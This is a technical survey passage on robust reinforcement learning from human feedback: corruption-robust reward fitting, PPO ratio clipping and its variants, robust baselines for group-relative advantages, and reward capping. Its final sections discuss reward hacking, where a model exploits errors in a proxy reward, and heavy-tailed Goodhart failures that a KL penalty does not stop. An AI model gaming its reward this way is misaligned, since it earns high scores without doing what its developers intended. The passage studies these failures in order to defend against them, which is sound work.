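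Im and Li expect a higher error if the flips fall in the worst places instead of at random. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Nika and colleagues, 2025) studies this harder case, in which an adversary may change a share e of the comparisons in any way. The method fits the reward model by trimmed maximum likelihood, which jointly searches for the model's parameters and the share 1 − e of comparisons that those parameters fit best, and ignores the rest. A robust reinforcement learning algorithm then trains on the resulting reward.

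Their guarantee covers models that are linear in known features, and it depends on how well the data cover the possible responses. If the comparisons carry information about every direction of the reward parameters, the bound on the loss in true reward, compared with the best policy, is almost proportional to e. Under a weaker condition the bound grows like e^(1/4), so halving it requires reducing e to a sixteenth of its value. In that case the method also has to be pessimistic, which means choosing, from the reward parameters that fit the data reasonably well, those under which the best policy earns least. Another algorithm achieves a better rate under a different coverage condition. None of these bounds falls to zero as the dataset grows, because the adversary corrupts the same share of the new data.

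Trimming by likelihood exaggerates the difference in reward when annotators genuinely disagree. If 90 of 100 annotators prefer one response, the ordinary estimate of the difference is 2.20. Dropping the 5% of labels that fit worst removes five of the ten dissenters and raises the estimate to 2.89. Dropping 10% removes all ten, and the estimate has no finite value.

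## What does ratio clipping in policy-gradient training bound?

Ratio clipping limits how far training keeps pushing a token in the direction of its advantage. It does not limit the size of the advantage, so one wrong reward can dominate the first step on a batch. It also lets one kind of gradient grow far beyond its normal size.

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, proposed the rule so that training could safely take several steps on the same batch. In language models, the algorithm usually applies it to each token, which is a word or part of a word, and maximises the average of

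min(w · A, clip(w, 1 − δ, 1 + δ) · A)

Here w is the probability ratio for that token, and A is the advantage. If w lies outside the range, the clip function moves it to the nearer end. With the common setting of δ = 0.2, the range runs from 0.8 to 1.2.

### Four cases

The gradient of w is w · ∇log π, so the unclipped product contributes w · A · ∇log π to the step. Outside the range, the clipped product is constant, so its gradient is zero. The objective uses the smaller of the two products. With a ratio of 1.5 and an advantage of 1, the products are 1.5 and 1.2, so the minimum is the constant and the token contributes nothing. With the same ratio and an advantage of −1, they are −1.5 and −1.2, so the minimum is the unclipped product and the token keeps its full gradient. The table gives the weight on A · ∇log π in every case.

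| Advantage | Ratio below 0.8 | Ratio from 0.8 to 1.2 | Ratio above 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | w | w | 0 |
| Negative | 0 | w | w, with no upper limit |

Schulman and colleagues wanted a pessimistic objective, which ignores a change in the ratio only when it would improve the objective. A high ratio with a negative advantage means training has made a token more likely although its response was worse than average, so a correction makes sense. But the rule doesn't limit the size of the correction. If a token's probability has risen from 0.001 to 0.05, its ratio is 50 and its gradient gets 50 times its original weight. The only limit on the ratio is 1 divided by the token's original probability, which is 1,000 here.

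Huber's psi function would hold the weight at 1.2 for any ratio above the limit. PPO instead drops the weight to zero, as a rule that rejects outliers would, but on only one side for each sign of the advantage. A statistician rejects an observation because it lies far from the others, whereas PPO can drop a token from an ordinary response because the model has already moved far enough in the desired direction.

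The rule does not bound the ratio either. The algorithm checks the ratio before each step, so a large step can take it from 1.15 to 1.6. After a token's own gradient falls to zero, the gradients of other tokens can still move its probability further because they change the same parameters.

The rule nevertheless made training much more stable in the original experiments, on seven simulated robotics tasks. Schulman and colleagues scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. With δ = 0.2, the average score was 0.82. Without clipping, it was −0.39, mainly because one task went very badly. Penalizing the KL divergence from the previous policy instead of clipping gave an average of 0.74 at its best setting.

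### The first step on each batch

Every ratio starts at 1, so PPO's first step on a batch is the same as without clipping. In the earlier example, where one of ten responses has a reward of 100, that response has an advantage of 89.1. Unless the algorithm rescales advantages within the group, the first step weights that response's gradient by the full 89.1.

If that step takes the response's tokens past a ratio of 1.2, the rule drops them from later steps on the same batch. Ratio clipping can therefore limit how many updates an extreme advantage contributes to, but it doesn't limit the size of the first contribution. An algorithm that takes only one step per batch never triggers the rule.

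However, many developers generate responses with one program and compute gradients with another, and rounding differences give the same model slightly different probabilities in each. If the generating program supplies the denominator of the ratio, the ratio can differ from 1 before training has changed anything. Wu and Xu (2026) measured this in *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* for the first token of responses from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. With 16-bit BF16 numbers, 0.2% to 0.3% of sampled tokens had ratios outside the range from 0.8 to 1.2. With the weights rounded to 8 bits, 10.7% did, and the sampled ratios ran from 0.29 to 5.0. PPO would drop about half of these out-of-range tokens at the first step if their ratios were unrelated to the signs of their advantages.

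### Heavy tails in simulated robots

In *On Proximal Policy Optimization's Heavy-tailed Gradients* (2021), Garg, Zhanson and colleagues examined whether PPO's clipping rules work as robust estimators. They trained policies on eight tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and measured the kurtosis of the gradients' lengths. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the squared variance, so a few extreme values raise it sharply.

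At the first step on each batch, the gradients' tails grew heavier as training went on. The heavy tails disappeared when Garg and colleagues divided each gradient by its advantage, which showed that the advantages were the source. Most of the extreme advantages were negative, while the positive advantages stayed light-tailed. The likely cause was that the reward-predicting network used as the baseline overestimated the rewards of actions that turned out badly.

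At later steps on the same batch, the probability ratios made the tails heavier still. For a policy that draws its actions from a normal distribution, a small increase in spread is enough to produce heavy tails. If the new standard deviation is σ₁ and the old one is a smaller σ₂, the probability that the ratio exceeds a large value t falls roughly like t^(−a), with

a = σ₁²/(σ₁² − σ₂²)

Increasing the standard deviation by 10% gives a = 5.8, so the ratio's sixth and higher moments are infinite. Increasing it by more than 41% makes the ratio's variance infinite.

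PPO's clipping rules offset the heavy tails that came from the ratios but not those that came from the advantages. When Garg and colleagues also clipped negative advantages, with a limit tuned for each task, performance improved on five of the eight tasks.

They then removed ratio clipping, a similar clip on the loss of the reward-predicting network, and gradient clipping, and used a geometric median of means instead. This version of the median of means for gradients splits the batch into blocks, averages the gradients in each block, and takes the point with the smallest total distance to those averages. If the block averages are the four gradients from the batch-clipping example above, (2, 0), (2, 1), (2, −1) and (−30, 40), their geometric median is (2, 0). Moving the last one further out along the same line would not change the median. The method resists bad examples as long as they affect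 fewer than half of the blocks.

On seven of the eight tasks, this clearly improved on training without clipping and came close to standard PPO. It did not beat PPO, even though it also limits the effect of extreme advantages. The result supports the view that, at least in these tasks, much of what the three clipping rules do is control heavy tails.

### Which tokens does the rule drop in language models?

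These results may not carry over to language models. A language model chooses from a finite vocabulary, so its ratios cannot have infinite variance, and many training algorithms bound the advantages by normalising them within a group of responses. Ratio clipping also affects few tokens on average. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that it usually affects fewer than 1% of tokens in training with GRPO, a relative of PPO that compares responses to the same prompt. In their own runs on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it never affected more than 0.2%.

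Clipping can have a large effect on particular tokens even when its average effect is low. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), the Chinese company MiniMax's report on one of its reasoning models, describes such a case. The model failed to develop long chains of reasoning when trained with GRPO. Words such as "However", "Wait" and "Recheck", which often mark the point where a model reconsiders, were rare in the original model's output. Their ratios rose quickly, and after the first update, clipping excluded them from later updates on the same batch. MiniMax made 16 rounds of updates per batch, so these tokens missed most of the training. Raising the upper limit, as a variant of GRPO called DAPO does, helped less than MiniMax had hoped.

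The ratio measures the relative change in a token's probability, so rare tokens reach the limit first. An increase from 0.001 to 0.002 gives a ratio of 2, although the model still almost never samples the token. Going from 0.5 to 0.59 adds far more probability but gives a ratio of 1.18, which is within the limit.

Below the limit, the ratio creates a different imbalance. *When Importance Sampling Misallocates Credit* (2025) points out that tokens with positive advantages get more weight once their probability has risen, which raises it further, while those whose probability has lagged get less. The upper limit eventually stops this loop, but only after the loop has favoured tokens whose probability had already risen.

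### Limiting the weight without dropping the token

MiniMax's solution was CISPO (clipped importance sampling policy optimisation), which limits the ratio's size but never drops a token. Each token contributes

min(w, c) · A · ∇log π

where c is an upper limit and the algorithm treats min(w, c) as a constant when it computes the gradient. This is Huber's operation applied to the ratio. It also limits the case that PPO leaves open, in which a token with a negative advantage has a high ratio. The advantage remains unlimited, as in PPO.

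In a comparison on Qwen2.5-32B, CISPO matched DAPO's score on problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics contest, in half as many training steps. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) shows that the company still uses CISPO, and *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) cites a study by Khatri and colleagues that found CISPO had the best final performance among recent algorithms. However, Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026) found mixed results in *From log π to π*, where they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with CISPO and with GRPO. CISPO scored higher on AIME 2024 (34.8% against 33.2%) but lower on AIME 2025 (25.8% against 27.7%).

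Other methods reduce the weight gradually. Fu and colleagues proposed DGPO, which shrinks the weight of a token with a negative advantage as its ratio falls below the lower limit, instead of cutting it to zero. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes a gate that gives full weight at a ratio of 1 and fades smoothly on both sides, faster for negative advantages. Its effect resembles a redescending psi function. Masked sequence-level importance sampling is closer to trimming. According to *Regularized Score Centering* (2026), it accepts or rejects each response as a whole and leaves the ratios of accepted responses unchanged.

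TOPR, which the RLHF Book covers, also works on whole responses. It applies no ratio to responses with positive rewards. For responses with negative rewards, it caps the ratio at 1, whereas PPO sets no upper limit in that case.

The next table compares the weights on A · ∇log π, with an upper limit of 1.2 for CISPO and both decay parameters set to 1 for DGPO.

| Rule and sign of the advantage | Ratio 0.5 | Ratio 1.1 | Ratio 1.5 | Ratio 5 |
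|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, positive | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO, negative | 0 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 5 |
| CISPO, either sign | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| DGPO, positive | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| DGPO, negative | 0.31 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 5 |
| TOPR, positive | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| TOPR, negative | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Fu and colleagues criticise CISPO for continuing to push down tokens whose probability is already close to zero. If the weight also has a lower limit of, say, 0.8, such a token keeps a weight of 0.8 when its advantage is negative, which they argue destabilises training. The criticism doesn't apply to CISPO as MiniMax uses it, because MiniMax sets no effective lower limit and the weight falls to zero along with the ratio.

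### How large is the bias?

Limiting a ratio makes the gradient less variable but biases it. Wu and Xu derived a bound on this bias for rules that clip the ratio to the range from 1 − c to 1 + c and keep the gradient:

bias ≤ A_max · G · E[max(0, |w − 1| − c)]

Here A_max is the largest possible advantage and G is the largest possible length of ∇log π for one token. Only the part of each ratio outside the clipping range contributes to the bias, so the bias is zero when the range covers every ratio. In their test with 8-bit weights and an artificial advantage, ignoring the ratio gave a bias of 11.4% of the gradient's length. Clipping the ratio between 0.8 and 1.2 reduced the bias to 5.5%.

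Dropping a token removes more of its weight than clipping does. For a token with a positive advantage and a ratio of 1.3, clipping the weight at 1.2 reduces it by 0.1, while PPO drops the token and removes all 1.3. The difference matters most just above the limit, where the token is hardly unusual.

A narrower range is therefore not always more cautious. In *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping*, Su, Liu and colleagues (2026) derived a bound on how close PPO comes to a point where the true gradient is zero. One term in the bound comes from clipping and is proportional to κ(1 + 1/δ)², where κ limits how far the policy may drift while a batch is reused. For the same drift, halving δ from 0.2 to 0.1 makes this term 3.4 times as large. The term is an upper limit, so the actual bias may grow more slowly.

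Both bounds assume that the advantages are bounded. Ratio clipping can't guarantee this, so some other part of the algorithm has to.

PPO has another bias that does not come from clipping. The ratio corrects for the change in each token's probability but not in the probability of the text before it. Siboni (2026), in *Free Everywhere, Exact on Trees*, measured the effect in a toy model with a vocabulary of four tokens and sequences of six, small enough to compute exactly. At the largest drift tested, the cosine between PPO's average gradient without clipping and the true gradient was only 0.20 (1 means the same direction). Multiplying by the ratios of all earlier tokens removes the bias, but it raised the mean squared error of the estimated improvement from 0.30 to 2.90. Raising that product to the power of 0.25 was a better compromise, with an error of 0.20 and a cosine of 0.53.

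In an artificial task where the right ending depended on the beginning, a power of 0.1 improved the average reward of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, by 6.7 percentage points over PPO early in training, and it helped in all 16 paired runs. When the right ending did not depend on the beginning, the gain was 1.9 points and only half the runs improved. Ratio clipping reduces this bias indirectly, by discouraging the drift that causes it. In one of Siboni's easier scheduling tasks, a clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2 kept the bias so small that the correction brought no significant gain.

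### Can clipping bias teach a model anything?

In 2025, Shao and colleagues reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved at mathematics when trained with random rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and the gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025. Shao and colleagues attributed the improvement to clipping bias, which they thought reinforced the model's existing tendency to reason in the style of computer code.

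The four cases show how this could work. When rewards are random, positive and negative advantages are equally likely, and their effects cancel on average. But above a ratio of 1.2, PPO drops the gradient from positive advantages and keeps the gradient from negative ones, so it tends to push the token's probability back down. A token that starts with a probability above 0.83 avoids this push because its probability would have to exceed 1 to reach that ratio. Rare tokens can reach it and be pushed down. Below a ratio of 0.8, the bias reverses and pushes probabilities back up. The net result could be a model that more often does what it was already likely to do.

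Chen and colleagues tested this explanation by training with random rewards, with and without clipping, and measuring accuracy on MATH-500.

| Model | Without clipping | With clipping |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | often improved | sometimes declined |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, then collapsed around step 150 | improved |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | not reported | no comparable gain |

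Accuracy in the two larger models could therefore improve with or without clipping. Clipping made Qwen2.5-Math-7B concentrate its probability on fewer responses, whereas its responses became more varied without clipping. Exploding gradients caused the Llama model's collapse, and clipping prevented them.

Chen and colleagues also argue that clipping bias is too small to matter. They calculated that, in their settings, the unclipped objective is at least about 17 times as large as the change made by the upper limit. This is weaker evidence than the experiments because, with random rewards, the unclipped part averages out to roughly zero, while a bias can accumulate. If the whole change had the same direction at every step, its total would match that of the random part after about 17², or roughly 300, steps. The calculation also concerns the value of the objective, while PPO drops a clipped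 token's entire gradient.

Another possible explanation is that the model was trained on the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On an uncontaminated set of problems, only correct rewards brought stable gains. Chen and colleagues consider this explanation insufficient because the distilled Llama model improved, while the smaller Qwen model, which may also have been trained on the problems, did not. But they also write that the Llama model's base and teacher both show signs of contamination, so its improvement does not rule this explanation out.

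They propose instead that strong models benefit because random rewards harm them less. If n of G responses to a prompt are correct, the expected loss of useful signal is n(G − n)/G. With 16 responses, the loss is 4 when half are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. This could explain why training is steadier in strong models, but not why they improve. The expected loss equals all the signal correct rewards would have provided, so on average no useful signal remains, however strong the model is.

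*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained two checkpoints of OLMo-2, saved at different points in its development, on the same stored responses with the same random rewards. The results differed, and the number of correct responses that happened to receive a reward cannot explain why, because it was identical for both. Prompts made entirely of random tokens, with no hint of a task, led to little improvement. What the model has already learned and the cues in its prompts therefore both seem to matter, but the experiments do not yet show how random rewards turn either into higher accuracy.

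## Do robust averages make group-based advantages more reliable?

Robust averages make group-based advantages more reliable when one reward lies far from the rest, as long as the algorithm limits both the extreme reward and its effect on the baseline. They help less when every reward is 0 or 1, because a lone correct answer is then an outlier whether the model reasoned its way to it or guessed.

GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) samples G responses to one prompt, scores them and gives each response the advantage

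A = (R − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

GRPO computes its baseline from the group, so it needs no second network to predict rewards. Dividing by the standard deviation puts the advantages for all prompts on the same scale.

### One extreme reward

Suppose a scoring error adds a large amount D to one of the G rewards, which raises the mean by D/G. Once D dwarfs the ordinary differences, the faulty reward lies about D(G − 1)/G above the mean and the others about D/G below it. The standard deviation is then about D√(G − 1)/G, so D cancels when we divide:

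A → √(G − 1) for the faulty response

A → −1/√(G − 1) for every other response

With eight responses, these limits are 2.65 and −0.38, whether the error adds a thousand or a million. With two responses, the advantages are 1 and −1 for any difference in reward. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that normalisation then keeps only the sign of the difference.

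GRPO therefore bounds every advantage, which ratio clipping does not do. But one extreme reward can nearly erase the differences between the other responses' advantages. Of the ten rewards used earlier, nine are between 0.6 and 1.4 and one is 100. If the last reward were 1.0, the advantages would range from −1.63 to 1.63. With the reward of 100, the nine ordinary responses all get advantages between −0.35 and −0.32, so training discourages the best of them almost as strongly as the worst.

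Normalisation can also turn a trivial difference in reward into a large advantage. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes this in groups where every response fails and a small extra reward term supplies most of the variation. If one of eight failed responses earns a bonus of 0.01, its advantage is 2.65, the same as if it had been the only one to solve the problem.

### Why a robust centre is not enough

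Replacing the mean with a robust centre, such as the median, is not enough to make group-based advantages reliable, as Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) proved in *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation*. The centre does not follow a faulty reward, so the distance between them grows with the error. If the algorithm divides that distance by a scale that does not grow with the error, the faulty response's advantage grows without limit. If the scale does grow with the error, that advantage stays bounded, but all the others shrink to zero.

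Their solution transforms each reward's distance u from the centre before computing the scale:

χ(u) = u / √(1 + (u/κ)²)

This function barely changes small distances and levels off at κ or −κ for large ones, so it is a smooth version of Huber's psi function. The algorithm then divides by the root mean square of the transformed distances, and the faulty reward can now inflate that divisor only up to a limit.

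The table applies four rules to the ten rewards. The last three use the median as the centre, and the fourth sets κ to 1.

| Centre and scale | Advantage for reward 0.6 | Advantage for reward 1.4 | Advantage for reward 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, standard deviation (GRPO) | −0.35 | −0.32 | 3.00 |
| Median, root mean square distance | −0.01 | 0.01 | 3.16 |
| Median, median absolute deviation | −1.80 | 1.40 | 396 |
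| Median, bounded distances | −1.04 | 0.84 | 2.54 |

Only the last rule both limits the extreme response and preserves a useful comparison among the others. It still reinforces the faulty response more than any other, because the map levels off instead of falling back toward zero. κ also has to suit the rewards, because too small a value compresses genuine differences and too large a value fails to limit outliers.

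A robust baseline can leave the training objective unchanged. The average of ∇log π over the model's own responses is zero, so subtracting a baseline doesn't change the expected gradient if each response's baseline depends only on the other responses. The median of the others meets this condition. Li and colleagues also show that dividing by a scale computed from the others preserves the direction of each prompt's expected gradient but changes the prompt's weight. The bounded map does change the objective, because it alters the rewards themselves.

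### Why two-level protection needs nine responses

The full method, RoVR-GSPO, divides the rewards into blocks and computes a robust centre for each block. It then takes the median of these centres and corrects it using several quantiles. On clean normal data, a median has 57% more variance than a mean. With nine quantiles and many blocks, the correction reduces this excess to about 7%, not counting any variance added by using robust centres within the blocks.

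The method needs at least 2q + 1 blocks to outvote q completely bad ones, and at least 2s + 1 rewards per block to outvote s bad rewards inside each remaining block. Protection against one bad block and one bad reward in each remaining block therefore takes at least 3 × 3 = 9 responses, so a group of eight can have either kind of protection but not both.

The protection also depends on where the bad rewards fall. A plain median of nine rewards withstands any four bad ones. Three blocks of three can withstand five if three fill one block and the other two fall in separate blocks, but they can fail with only four if two land in one block and two in another.

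Li and colleagues simulated both arrangements with 128 observations in eight blocks, shifting 16 of them by 8 standard deviations. When they spread the shifted observations evenly across the blocks, the typical error was 1.01 for the ordinary median of means and 0.27 for their method. When all 16 filled one block, both methods had an error of 0.12, while a single robust centre for all the data had an error of 0.27.

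### Robust averages over tokens

RoVR-GSPO builds on GSPO, a relative of GRPO. GSPO computes one probability ratio for a whole response by averaging the logarithms of its tokens' ratios. A few unusual tokens can distort this average and change whether the algorithm clips the response, so Li and colleagues replaced the average with a differentiable version of their robust centre.

The robust average was tested on stored responses by shifting the log-ratios of selected tokens. When the shifted tokens were a run making up a fifth of each response, the robust average moved 87% less than the ordinary one, but upward shifts still changed the clipping decision for about 48% of responses under either method. The clipping range was only 0.9997 to 1.0004, and the robust average moved about fifteen times the distance from 1 to the upper limit. With one extreme token per response, the robust average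 moved 26% less than the ordinary one, and the clipping decision changed for 19.4% of responses instead of 22.5%.

A similar test on rewards supports the argument against changing only the centre. Li and colleagues took 5,000 groups of 16 responses scored by a reward model and shifted one score in each group by 16 standard deviations. The differences among the other responses' advantages shrank to 3.6% of their original size under standard normalisation, 3.5% with a robust centre alone, and 52% with bounded distances.

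In training, RoVR-GSPO had a higher average score than GSPO in all 20 comparisons across two models, two kinds of reward and five mathematics benchmarks. Averaged over the benchmarks, its advantage with Qwen3-4B-Base was 2.1 percentage points when a rule checked the answers and 4.0 when a learned reward model scored them. With OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, the advantages were 1.3 and 2.0 points. The larger gains with a learned reward model fit the theory, since a rule that scores answers as right or wrong can't produce an extreme reward.

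However, making the advantages robust accounts for little of the improvement. On Qwen with the reward model, changing only the advantages added 1.0 point, changing only the token average added 2.2, and changing both added 4.0. Two thirds of that 1.0 point came from solving, on average, one more of the 30 problems in AIME 2025. Li and colleagues did not add faulty rewards during training, so their results do not show how much the method protects a model from them.

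They also trained both models to summarise government reports, with eight summaries per prompt, which is too few for both levels of protection. The score for word overlap with reference summaries rose from 0.309 to 0.333 for Qwen and from 0.552 to 0.553 for OLMo. These results come from one run per method.

### Median baselines in small groups

When a group has only two or four responses, an ordinary high reward can shift the mean enough to turn a good response's advantage negative. *MC-GRPO* (Kim, 2026) found that these sign errors are most frequent in such small groups. Deliberately reversing the signs of 5% of the advantages during training lowered accuracy by about 4%.

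MC-GRPO samples one extra response, uses the median reward as the baseline and divides by the median absolute deviation. The response with the median reward has an advantage of zero, so the algorithm leaves it out of the gradient and still trains on the same number of responses. The table shows the gain over GRPO in percentage points by the number of responses used for training.

| Model and benchmark | 2 responses | 4 responses | 8 responses |
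|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, GSM8K | 4.6 | 2.7 | 0.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GSM8K | 1.4 | 2.4 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH-500 | 3.6 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | 3.1 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 4.6 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

The average gain falls from 3.5 points with two responses to 0.9 with eight, as we would expect if the median mainly compensates for a noisy mean. Training took between 6% and 26% longer. The extra response alone does not explain the gain. When Kim gave GRPO an extra response but kept the mean, GSM8K accuracy with two training responses rose only from 78.9% to 79.7%, while MC-GRPO reached 83.5%. However, Kim's tables are inconsistent about whether MC-GRPO drew one or two extra responses in that run.

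The formula works poorly when rewards take only two values. In an odd-sized group, more than half of the responses then share the median reward, so the median absolute deviation is zero. A small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero, but it then determines the size of the advantages. If the constant is 0.0001, a lone correct answer with a reward of 1 has an advantage of 10,000. The mathematical rewards in Kim's experiments are often close to this case, so gradient clipping and Adam, which limit or rescale the resulting steps, may matter a great deal.

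A median baseline also changes which responses the model learns from. With rewards of 0 and 1, the baseline is 0 if most answers are wrong, so only correct answers have a non-zero advantage. If most answers are correct, the baseline is 1 and only wrong answers have a non-zero advantage. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) replaces the mean with an adjustable quantile, which lets developers choose the success rate at which training switches from correct answers to wrong ones.

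### Optimising a median instead of a mean

Another option is to optimize the robust statistic itself. *Order-Grad* (Parmas, Kim and colleagues, 2026) derives unbiased gradients for any weighted average of sorted rewards, including medians and trimmed means. When the objective is the median of three rewards, a response's advantage is the average median across all sets of three that contain it, minus the average across those that don't.

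Suppose four responses have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 100. The three sets of three that contain the 100 have medians of 2, 3 and 3, which average 2.67. The only set without it has a median of 2, so the response with a reward of 100 gets an advantage of 0.67. The response with a reward of 3 also gets 0.67, and the other two get −0.67. Raising the 100 to a million doesn't change these advantages. An exploit with an enormous reward would have no more influence than an ordinary good response, though training would still reinforce it.

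Parmas and colleagues tested robustness on a simple regression problem in which 12% of the labels followed a different line from the rest. After training, the mean squared error on clean data was 1.1 for the ordinary mean, 0.066 for a trimmed mean and 0.064 for the median. Noise in the clean data accounts for 0.0625, so the trimmed mean and the median both came close to the lowest possible error.

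Their language-model experiments instead gave more weight to the highest rewards, by maximising the average of the best two out of four. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this lowered average accuracy on a single attempt from 42.3% under GRPO to 40.6%, but raised the chance of at least one correct answer in 256 attempts from 77.6% to 79.8%. Such an objective would magnify the effect of a reward model's largest errors, so these results don't show whether trimming would help a language model.

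### One correct answer in sixteen

With right-or-wrong rewards, GRPO's advantages depend only on how many responses are correct:

A = √(number wrong / number correct) for a correct response

A = −√(number correct / number wrong) for a wrong response

A correct response has an advantage of 1 when half of the group is correct. If it is the only correct response among 16, its advantage is √15, or 3.87, which is also the limit for an extreme reward.

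*Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (Wang, Basu and colleagues, 2026) argues that this amplification can teach a model to guess. As *PAPO* (2026) also notes, a lucky guess gets the same advantage as a rigorous derivation. Suppose a model solves 10% of its attempts at a four-option question by reasoning and guesses at random in the rest. It answers correctly 0.1 + 0.9/4 = 32.5% of the time, so more than two thirds of its correct answers are guesses.

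Lone successes are rare on four-option questions, however. If a model guesses every time, an average of four out of 16 answers are correct, and exactly one is correct in only 5% of groups. Lone successes are more common when there are about twenty possible answers. If the answer is a whole number from −10 to 10 and the model guesses each with equal probability, exactly one guess is correct in 37% of groups. Wang and colleagues found that 24% of the problems in the MATH training set have answers in this range, even though the set's problems aren't multiple-choice.

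The average amplification is also smaller than one might infer from the figure of 3.87. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) derives the weight that GRPO gives to raising the success rate on each prompt. With 16 responses, this weight always lies between 1.88 and 3.87. The formula gives 1.93 at a success rate of one half and 2.20 at one quarter, so normalisation gives a four-option question answered by pure guessing only about 14% more weight than a prompt answered correctly half the time.

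Wang and colleagues proposed SignBalance, which gives every correct response an advantage of 1 and sets the negative advantages to balance the positive ones. They trained Qwen2.5 models on MATH and averaged accuracy over eight benchmarks, with a different set of benchmarks for each model size.

| Method | 0.5 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 34.2% | 42.8% |
| GRPO without division by the standard deviation (Dr. GRPO) | 34.2% | 42.5% |
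| DAPO | 36.3% | 42.6% |
| SignBalance | 36.6% | 43.8% |

The smaller model gained 6.3 points on SAT-Math and 5.9 on AQuA, both multiple-choice tests, but lost 3.0 on MATH-500, which has free-form answers. The SAT-Math scores are multiples of 1/64, so that gain amounts to about four questions. Wang and colleagues chose each run's best checkpoint by its score on these same benchmarks, but they show that SignBalance stayed ahead on three multiple-choice tests for most of training.

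The results for Dr. GRPO cast doubt on the explanation. Dr. GRPO omits the division by the standard deviation, as *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) confirms. A lone success in a group of 16 then has an advantage of 0.94, against 0.5 for a success in an evenly split group, so the amplification falls from 3.9 times to 1.9 times. If the amplification did much harm, halving it should have helped, but Dr. GRPO scored no better than GRPO at either size. The experiments also don't measure how often the models guessed during training.

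SignBalance's gains may instead come from how it treats wrong answers. When 15 of 16 responses are correct, it gives the one wrong response an advantage of −15, compared with −3.87 under GRPO. *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) warns that even GRPO's large penalties for rare failures can make training unstable.

Reducing the influence of lone successes also makes new strategies harder to learn, because a model's first success with a new strategy is usually the only success in its group. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026), whether a training run learned a rare strategy depended mainly on how many groups contained at least one success with it, and a second success in the same group added little. Showing the same 400 problems eight times instead of once raised the number of runs that learned the strategy from one in ten to all ten. An objective based on the median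 of three would give the model nothing to learn from in a group with one success, since no set of three responses could contain two correct answers.

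## Does capping the reward reduce reward hacking?

Capping the reward can reduce reward hacking, because it limits how much a model can gain from any single exploit. In experiments with PPO, a lower fixed cap led to a lower proxy reward but better responses. The benefit depends on how the limit is set, though. When the same experimenters clipped rewards to within one standard deviation of their running average, the model lost essentially every comparison with its starting point. A cap also means that the model gains nothing by improving a response whose reward already reaches it.

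### When a KL penalty is not enough

The usual defence against errors in the proxy reward is the KL penalty. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this defence can fail when the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. They write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the error.

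Suppose the reference model's proxy reward exceeds t with a probability of 1/t³, so one response in a billion scores above 1,000. A new model could behave like the reference model except that 0.1% of its responses score above 1,000. This raises the average proxy reward by about 1.5 at a KL divergence of only 0.013. If instead one response in a million scores above a million, the average rises by the same amount at a KL divergence of 0.00003. The KL divergence needed for this gain keeps falling further out in the tail, so for any proxy reward and any KL limit, some model achieves that reward within that limit. If the extreme scores come from errors, the true reward hardly changes, because almost all responses are the same as before.

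The trick stops working when the tail is lighter. If the probability of exceeding t is e^(−t), raising the average by 1 in this way requires a KL divergence of about 1, no matter how far into the tail the extra responses lie. Kwa and colleagues proved more generally that with light tails, a small KL divergence allows only a small rise in the average.

The heavy-tail result applies to language models because the reward depends only on the finished text, and the right token probabilities can produce any mix of finished texts. The proof shows only that harmful models exist within the KL limit. Whether training finds one depends on the algorithm and the starting point.

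Light tails alone do not make the proxy reward safe to maximise. Kwa and colleagues proved that the true reward grows without limit as β falls towards zero, but they assumed that the true reward has no upper bound and that the error is independent of it. They also gave an example where the second assumption fails. The true reward follows a standard normal distribution, and the error is normal with a variance of 4 when the true reward lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. Nearly all very high scores then come from responses with large errors, whose true reward is at most 1. Selecting for ever higher scores therefore brings the average true reward close to 1 and no further. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but normal errors favour the top of the range.)

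Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, worked out the case where the true reward and the error are both normal and correlated. If their variances are a and b and their covariance is c, the average true reward of responses that score above a high value m is about

m · (a + c)/(a + b + 2c)

This grows with m whenever a is larger than b. But with a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the factor is −0.25, so selecting for higher scores lowers the true reward even though neither tail is heavy. Such errors arise when the reward model overrates the responses that people like least.

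### How heavy are the tails of real reward models?

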